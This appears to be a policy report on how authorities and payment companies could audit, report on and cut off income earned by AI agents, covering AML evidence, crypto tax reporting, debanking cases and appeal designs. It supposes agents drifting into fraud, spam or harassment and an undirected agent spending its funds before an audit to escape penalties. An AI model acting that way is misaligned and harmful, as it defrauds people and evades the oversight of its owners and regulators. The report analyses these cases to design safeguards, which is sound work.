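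Many routine cash reports go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of those filed between 2014 and 2023. Banks must file one for any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, suspicious or not, so the share is weak evidence of how often agencies read reports that a bank chose to make.

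Filing more suspicious transaction reports does not reliably lead to more convictions for money laundering. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared 28 EU countries, using reports filed between 2006 and 2014 and convictions up to two years later. At first, convictions seemed to rise with reports, though less than proportionally. This relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the general upward trend in both numbers. The data are patchy. They also cover only laundering convictions, so reports may still have helped to convict people of fraud or drug dealing.

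Jensen and colleagues discuss one likely reason, which the economist Előd Takáts describes in his "crying wolf" model. A bank that faces heavy fines for missing a suspicious payment, and no penalty for reporting an innocent one, will report almost anything. The authorities then have more reports to read and learn less from each. A duty to report every odd payment by an AI agent could easily have the same result, because agents can make so many payments and people know so little about which ones are normal.

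Fast reports of a known theft do much better. In 2025, victims and their banks used FinCEN's rapid-response programme to report $362.6 million in stolen money. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million during the year. However, the programme received only 392 referrals, averaging more than $900,000 each, so an agent that took $300 at a time would be unlikely to be referred to it.

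### How much criminal money the authorities intercept

The best-known estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind it: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

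Pol concedes that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". The $3 billion looks low compared with later European figures. OCCRP's *Europol* reports that EU countries seized about €8.2 billion in 2020 and 2021, or about €4.1 billion a year, though courts return some of it to its owners. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimated that EU authorities froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* gives a later estimate of 2.2% to 4.4% for seizures.

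The total for criminal income is even less certain. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2011) estimated it at 2.3% to 5.5% of the world economy, and Europol warns that many such totals are "mythical numbers" based on unclear methods. Even if Pol's figure were too low by a factor of 20 or more, criminals would still keep over 95% of their money.

Another criticism is that the share intercepted ignores what criminals spend to avoid interception. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) draws on the seized accounts of six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia in suitcases, typically €300,000 at a time. Changing the cash into €500 notes cost 3%, each courier took another 2% to 3%, and the total cost was 10% to 15%, compared with about 0.5% for a bank transfer.

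Readers of the blog objected that six cases cannot represent the whole drug trade, and that the smugglers who collected these fees were criminals too. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering is becoming harder or more expensive, although the system helps the police build cases. The controls may well impose a cost that has stopped rising.

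A laundering cost of 15% would not stop the agent in the worked example, because it would keep $34 of its $40 a day and its running costs are $30. The agent also may not need to launder its income. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models how the deterrent effect of laundering controls depends on the value of dirty money to a criminal who spends it directly. A drug dealer who wants a house needs money that a bank will accept, but an agent can buy computing from a willing supplier with the same stablecoins it received.

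Banks also have mixed motives for looking for laundered money. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that regulators have fined nearly every large US and western European bank for breaking anti-money-laundering laws, and that the fines either had no effect on share prices or raised them. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a laundering conspiracy and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

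### What platforms and crypto brokers must report

If the Danish results also hold for AI agents, the most useful change would be to require someone other than the earner to report an agent's income. Tax authorities have been extending such duties to online marketplaces and crypto companies, for reasons unrelated to AI.

EU law requires marketplaces to tell tax authorities each year what their sellers earned. For services, it covers work that individuals perform, so it is unclear whether a job done by software counts. A marketplace that believes a person did the job will report it anyway. US federal rules generally require payment platforms to file the equivalent, Form 1099-K, only for a seller who receives more than $20,000 and has more than 200 transactions in a year. The agent in the worked example earns $30 a day from its marketplace, or $10,950 a year, so the platform would not have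 to file the form.

The main international reporting standard for cryptocurrency is the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Exchanges, brokers and similar companies must identify their customers and report their yearly purchases, sales and transfers. The first countries began collecting data in 2026 and are due to share it in 2027. An exchange also reports the total value of a customer's transfers to wallets that it cannot connect to another financial company. Certain stablecoins that holders can redeem at face value fall instead under an older standard for bank accounts.

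US brokers that hold customers' coins report sales on Form 1099-DA, starting with sales made in 2025. Congress repealed a rule that would have extended this duty to some decentralised exchanges. Brokers may also leave out a customer's ordinary stablecoin sales if they total no more than $10,000 in a year. The form records what a customer sold, not what the customer earned, so auditors would need to match even a complete set of forms with other records.

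None of these rules reaches a payment from one self-custodied wallet to another, because no company handles it.

| Route of the agent's income | Who may have to report | What the tax authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace to a bank account | Marketplace or payment platform | The seller's yearly total, if above any threshold |
| Stablecoins to an account at an exchange | Exchange | Sales and, under CARF, transfers |
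| Stablecoins to a self-custodied wallet, then sold at an exchange | Exchange | The later sale or transfer, but not who first paid the agent or why |
| Stablecoins to a self-custodied wallet, then spent on computing | Nobody | Nothing from these reports |

An investigator can still trace the payments in the last row on the public blockchain, as others have traced sanctioned funds. But a tax office that receives no report has no particular reason to trace them.

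### Auditing an agent that received $9,000

Suppose an agent starts the year with empty wallets and receives $9,000 by December. Its owner declares $5,000 of income, which matches what its clients say they paid. The cloud company and the model supplier billed it $7,000 for computing.

An auditor who knows all the wallets would subtract the clients' payments from the receipts and find $4,000 unexplained. Even without knowing any of the wallets, an auditor can compare the computing bill with the declared income. The agent spent $2,000 more on computing than its clients paid, so money must have come from elsewhere.

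No general law treats this gap differently because an AI agent is involved. A tax auditor would ask the owner to explain the $4,000 and, in the United States, could treat any unexplained part as taxable income. US banks generally must report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more, but the threshold is $2,000 for money services businesses, which include most crypto exchanges. An exchange that saw the $4,000 and had grounds for suspicion would therefore have to report it, while a bank would not. A marketplace or wallet provider could suspend the agent if its contract allowed that.

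Much of the money may have an innocent source. The next table gives one possible outcome.

| Source of the $4,000 | Amount | Record needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between the agent's own wallets | $1,000 | Blockchain entry, and proof that one party controls both wallets | Anyone for the entry, the owner for the proof |
| Money the owner added | $1,500 | Withdrawal from the owner's exchange account | Exchange |
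| 300 payments of $5 from unknown wallets | $1,500 | Server logs showing what each buyer received | Owner or cloud host |

The transfer also changes the balance the auditor should expect. Only $8,000 came from outside, so after the $7,000 bill the wallets should hold $1,000. If they hold $200, another $800 was spent on something the owner has not mentioned.

A tax authority can usually order the owner, and any exchange or cloud company in its own country, to hand over these records. It needs another government's help to get them from a foreign company. A private auditor gets only what the owner chooses to share or a contract entitles the auditor to see. It may be impossible to question the unknown buyers, since an x402 purchase requires no account or name.

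The auditor must also find the agent's owner. Registering agents would help if it tied their wallets to a person, but the account holder may be a shell company. The United States set up a register of companies' real owners for such cases, but GAO reports that a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to report to it.

The last $1,500 could have come from honest data sales or a small scam. Only the server logs or complaints from buyers would show which. An auditor who charges $500 a day would cost that much in three days.

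The $5,000 that matched the clients' records could be the harmful part. If those clients paid for spam or harassment and the owner declared every dollar, the agent would pass this part of the audit, because comparing the records only detects income that somebody has hidden or forgotten to report.

### From finding income to discouraging harm

An audit can detect income from harmful activity after the agent has earned it. It can deter the harm only if someone expects the audit beforehand, has something to lose, and can change what the agent does.

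The lawful owner of a drifting agent fits that description best. Like the people in the Danish experiment, the owner files a tax return, and may learn from the audit that the agent is earning money in a way nobody intended. A marketplace could test this by warning a random half of its agents' owners that it will audit them. It would need to count complaints about the agents as well as declared income, because owners might respond only by improving their bookkeeping.

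An operator who uses an agent to commit fraud already risks prison, so a tax penalty adds little as a deterrent. Audits are more useful here for the evidence they produce, just as bank reports provide evidence for the IRS's criminal investigators.

With an undirected agent, no person receives the warning. The agent itself might respond if it plans ahead and considers possible penalties. An agent that learns by trial and error would need to incur the penalty and connect it with the conduct, which is hard when an audit comes a year later.

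Audits may fail to deter even an agent that calculates perfectly, because it cannot lose more than it has. If an agent with $200 in reserve could make $300 from a fraud, and an audit that uncovered the fraud would take everything, the agent would gain $300 if it succeeded and lose $200 if it was caught. The audit would therefore deter it only if the chance of detection was above 60%. If the agent had also posted a $1,000 bond, as Qu and colleagues suggest, a chance above 20% would be enough. Without a bond, the agent could spend the $300 and its reserve on computing before the audit, leaving nothing to take.

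## Wrongful cut-offs: what the case records show

The owner in the audit example might have had an innocent explanation for the whole $4,000, in which case a bank that closed the account without asking would have cut off a lawful business. There is no record yet of how often this happens to the owners of AI agents, but banks and card networks have refused to serve lawful people and companies for years, sometimes under pressure from officials or campaigners.

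### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that let fraudulent sellers take money from consumers' accounts. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors. Its reasoning resembled that of the spam researchers, since fraudsters need banks and banks are easier to find.

President Trump's order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (August 2025) makes the harshest version of the complaint, describing Operation Choke Point as a systematic effort by regulators to push banks away from lawful businesses the regulators disliked. The critics' best evidence was a list of "high-risk" merchants from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks. The list put gun and tobacco sellers alongside Ponzi schemes.

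The Justice Department said it was pursuing fraud through Operation Choke Point, and its first settlement supports this. Four Oaks Bank paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had let a payment processor take about $2.4 billion from consumers' accounts for clients that included fraudulent merchants and illegal gambling sites. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation. But some bank executives told the inspector general's staff that the FDIC's list of high-risk merchant types made them think the agency discouraged business with those merchants. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

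Nobody has a reliable count of the lawful businesses that lost accounts. A bank that earns little from a customer has reason to close the account at the first sign of a regulator's disapproval, so a regulator can cause closures without ordering any. A published list of risky types of AI agent could have the same effect.

### Card networks and adult material

Card networks can also exclude lawful sellers without official involvement. In 2013 they stopped serving websites that published police mug shots and charged people to remove them. Mastercard also dropped eight Holocaust-denial groups after a campaign by a political scientist. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* reports that Mastercard would not explain in detail why it dropped those groups and kept others. Mastercard's rules let it penalise anyone whose transactions reflect badly on its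 brand. The political scientist argued that a company may choose its business partners, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that vague rules were closing legal sites.

Sometimes a public official pressures payment companies to cut off a customer. Tom Dart, an Illinois sheriff, threatened card companies that served Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried many advertisements for sex, and in 2015 Visa and Mastercard suspended their services. Dart wanted to stop sex trafficking, but a federal appeals court ruled that his threats violated the site's right to free speech. In *Anti-Porn Groups Target Websites' Ability to Accept Credit Card Payments*, an opinion piece hostile to such campaigns, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2020) writes that officials had earlier asked Backpage to take cards because card records would help them track customers. After the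 cut-off, Backpage accepted Bitcoin and personal cheques, which prosecutors later presented as an attempt to hide crime. Similarly, a lawful AI agent that lost its bank account could be pushed to cryptocurrency, which could make it look more suspicious to the next company that checked it.

Visa and Mastercard had stronger grounds in December 2020, when they stopped card payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported videos of child abuse and rape there. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful material. Within days the site took down most of its videos because it had not verified who uploaded them. The cut-off probably contributed to the removal, but the intense publicity may have too. Performers who had broken no rules also lost card sales. In 2021 Mastercard set a clearer standard, requiring adult sites to verify the age and consent of everyone shown.

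In July 2025 the computer-game shop Steam removed hundreds of sexual games and banned content that broke its payment companies' rules. An Australian group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to act against games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse. Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, went much further than the group had asked. It hid all its adult games from search, thousands of works, because it feared losing the ability to pay any of its developers.

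Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, answered that Mastercard had never contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Both accounts may be true. Each company in the chain interprets the rule cautiously to protect itself, and the developer cannot find out who made the decision. If a payment processor complained about a few harmful agents on a freelance marketplace, the marketplace might ban every agent.

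### What regulators found when they reviewed account closures

In 2021–22, British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over concerns about financial crime, more than seven times as many as five years earlier, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures. The authority did not establish how many closures were mistakes.

In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage obtained internal documents from the private bank Coutts showing that staff had discussed his views when deciding to close his account. A law firm that reviewed the case for the bank's owner found the closure lawful and mostly commercial, though his views had been a factor. After the documents came out, the Financial Conduct Authority asked 34 firms about a year of account closures, and none reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's politics. But the firms were reporting on themselves, and their answers don't rule out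 closures in which politics was a lesser factor, as in Farage's case.

The OCC, which supervises the largest US banks, went further and read the banks' documents. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages. ("Debanking" is the political term for refusing or closing accounts.) *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Courtenay Brown, 2026) lists individual cases. PNC refused credit to a media company after staff objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused a conservative retailer, and its employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

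These cases rest on the banks' own files, so they are good evidence that some refusals were political. They do not show how common such refusals were, and the OCC acknowledged that it could not measure this. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) counted requiring extra review as a restriction, so its finding that all nine banks had restrictive policies does not mean that all nine refused customers. One group whose views worried TD Bank withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify anyway.

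Banks reply that the law requires them to vet customers for financial crime, and JPMorgan blames years of regulatory scrutiny for making the whole industry too cautious. The OCC accepts that such checks can justify a refusal but warns that they can also be a "pretext". Political pressure can also lead banks to close accounts. More than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost bank accounts in the first half of 2026 or shortly before, and Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that experts see this as a response to the administration's immigration policies.

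### The 2025 order on fair banking

The August 2025 order defines debanking as restricting a customer's financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the provider disfavours "for political reasons". It gave federal bank regulators 120 days to look for such practices, with fines among the possible penalties, and 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. Reputation risk is the danger that public disapproval of a customer will hurt the bank. The order also required lenders in the government's small-business loan programme to find customers they had wrongly refused and invite them back. It gives customers no right they can enforce in court.

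Covington's *Executive order raises temperature on debanking issues* (2025) notes that the executive order affects more institutions than the "fair access" rule that the OCC issued in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, which the Biden administration put on hold.

The main result so far is a joint rule by the OCC and the FDIC, in force since 9 June 2026, that forbids the two agencies to penalise a bank over reputation risk. They also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's views, or solely because the customer's lawful but politically disfavoured business might harm the bank's reputation. The FDIC (2026) explains that the agencies' reputation ratings had not helped to predict which banks would fail. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC issue reputational risk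 final rule* (2026).

Regulators have also encouraged banks to explain account closures. Banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report, because a suspect who learns of it might move the money or destroy evidence, and many therefore told customers almost nothing. In September 2026 five agencies stated that a bank may tell a customer that a delay or closure relates to suspected fraud. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) notes that the statement changes no legal duty. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues for making explanations compulsory. In Britain, for contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason, with exceptions for suspected crime.

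Enforcement against the banks themselves is less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised to act on debanking after the OCC's October report, but the bureau may run into the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

### Would these rules stop a bank from refusing AI agents?

The joint rule and the order probably don't stop banks from refusing agents in most cases. The joint rule restrains regulators, not banks. The order's definition covers refusals for political or religious reasons, so it does not cover a bank that turns agents away because it cannot tell who controls them or because they generate too many disputed payments. In addition, the customer is the agent's owner, who could still open an ordinary account.

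A blanket ban on AI agents would be riskier for a bank than case-by-case refusals, because under the order banking decisions should be "individualized, objective, and risk-based". The OCC listed cryptocurrency businesses among the nine sectors that banks had restricted, even though the banks had often cited financial crime as the reason. It could treat a ban on AI agents the same way, especially if a bank's internal messages showed that staff simply disliked AI.

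The rule could also hamper Denton's proposal that authorities deny service to agents in high-risk situations. Regulators could still act against illegal payments or measurable losses, but they could not quietly urge banks to drop a lawful kind of agent solely because it was unpopular and might embarrass the banks.

None of this gives anyone a general right to an account, and even banks lack one. The Supreme Court has declined to review a ruling that the Federal Reserve's regional banks may refuse an account to a legally eligible institution, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The order's reviews also concern institutions that bank regulators supervise, so they would offer little help against a marketplace or shop that blocks agents.

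### A detector that is usually right

Most wrongful cut-offs of AI agents might come from using a fairly accurate detector to find something rare, and have nothing to do with politics. Suppose a payment company has a million agent accounts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
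| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

If the company closes every flagged account, it cuts off 11 lawful accounts for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to reduce its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.09%.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 harmful accounts and about 100 lawful ones flagged. But two programs that use the same payment records tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test should use different evidence, such as the owner's explanation or the agent's server logs.

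### Appeals, temporary holds and limits

The cost of a mistake depends on what happens after an account is flagged. Suppose each account brings in $30 a day, like the marketplace account in the worked example, and reviewers correctly judge 90% of both harmful and lawful cases. The table compares four responses over 30 days, assuming every owner appeals where the response allows it.

| Response to a flag | Lawful income lost | Harmful income stopped |
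|---|---|---|
| Close the account, with no appeal | $9.0 million | $810,000 |
| Close it and decide an appeal after 10 days | $3.6 million | $756,000 |
| Limit it to $20 a day and decide after 10 days | $1.6 million | $576,000 |
| Hold all payments and decide after 2 days | $0.9 million | $729,000 |

The hold does well because it only delays money for the owners whom reviewers clear. But the company would need about 340 people to review 10,890 cases in two days, at half an hour each. If rushing reduced their accuracy to 70%, lawful owners would lose $2.7 million, more than under the $20 limit.

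Income is also an imperfect measure of what a cut-off achieves, because a harmful agent may do far more damage than it earns. Closing every flagged account without an appeal costs lawful owners about $10,000 for each harmful account closed. That could be worthwhile if the agent using each harmful account would otherwise steal $50,000, but not if it would send a few thousand spam messages.

An appeal must also be decided before the agent runs out of money. Without its marketplace account, the agent in the worked example would run out in ten days. Under the $20 limit, it could wait indefinitely because that $20 and the $10 from its website would cover its $30 running costs, but so could a harmful agent with the same finances.

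Many owners will not appeal, especially if nobody tells them why their accounts were closed. If only half of the lawful owners appealed, about 5,500 lawful accounts would stay closed instead of 999. Giving reasons would encourage appeals but might also warn a guilty operator. A hold reduces that risk because the operator cannot move the money in the meantime.

### Networks, regulators and courts

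Who makes the decision affects how fast it comes and what an innocent owner can do about it.

| Who decides | Speed | Accountability | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private network, under its contract | Hours or days | Often gives no detailed reasons | Internal appeal if the contract offers one, or another provider |
| Regulator, by rule | Months to make the rule | Published text, public comment, review by courts | Complaint to the agency, or a lawsuit against the rule |
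| Court, by order | Days for an emergency freeze, months or years for a full case | A judge weighs evidence and gives reasons | Appeal, and release of the money |

Only a private network is regularly fast enough to stop an agent that can empty its wallet in seconds, but the network's contract may let it punish conduct that no law forbids. The book chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* describes how payment and advertising companies agreed, without any binding law, to cut off websites that sold counterfeits. These agreements in effect introduced controversial measures from the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that the US Congress had failed to pass. Lawful sites could be harmed too, and a site that loses Visa, Mastercard and PayPal has few other ways to take payment.

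With a regulator's rule, everyone knows in advance what will lead to a cut-off, which matters to an owner whose agent is drifting and who wants to comply. But a rule is a poor tool for an emergency. The OCC and FDIC took more than seven months to turn a published proposal into a rule in force, and the proposal was not especially urgent or technically difficult.

Courts offer the best protection against wrongful cut-offs, but they usually rule so late that a small business could close long before the decision. Backpage waited about five months for its appeal ruling, and the users who challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions waited more than two years after the listing for theirs.

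A sensible policy would let a network hold payments for a few days on its own suspicion, as long as it gives a reason and a person reviews the case. Published rules could set the length of the hold and the grounds for it. Permanent exclusion from several networks at once, or confiscation of the balance, does much more damage and should require a court order. These safeguards depend on an owner coming forward, and an undirected agent has no one to do so.
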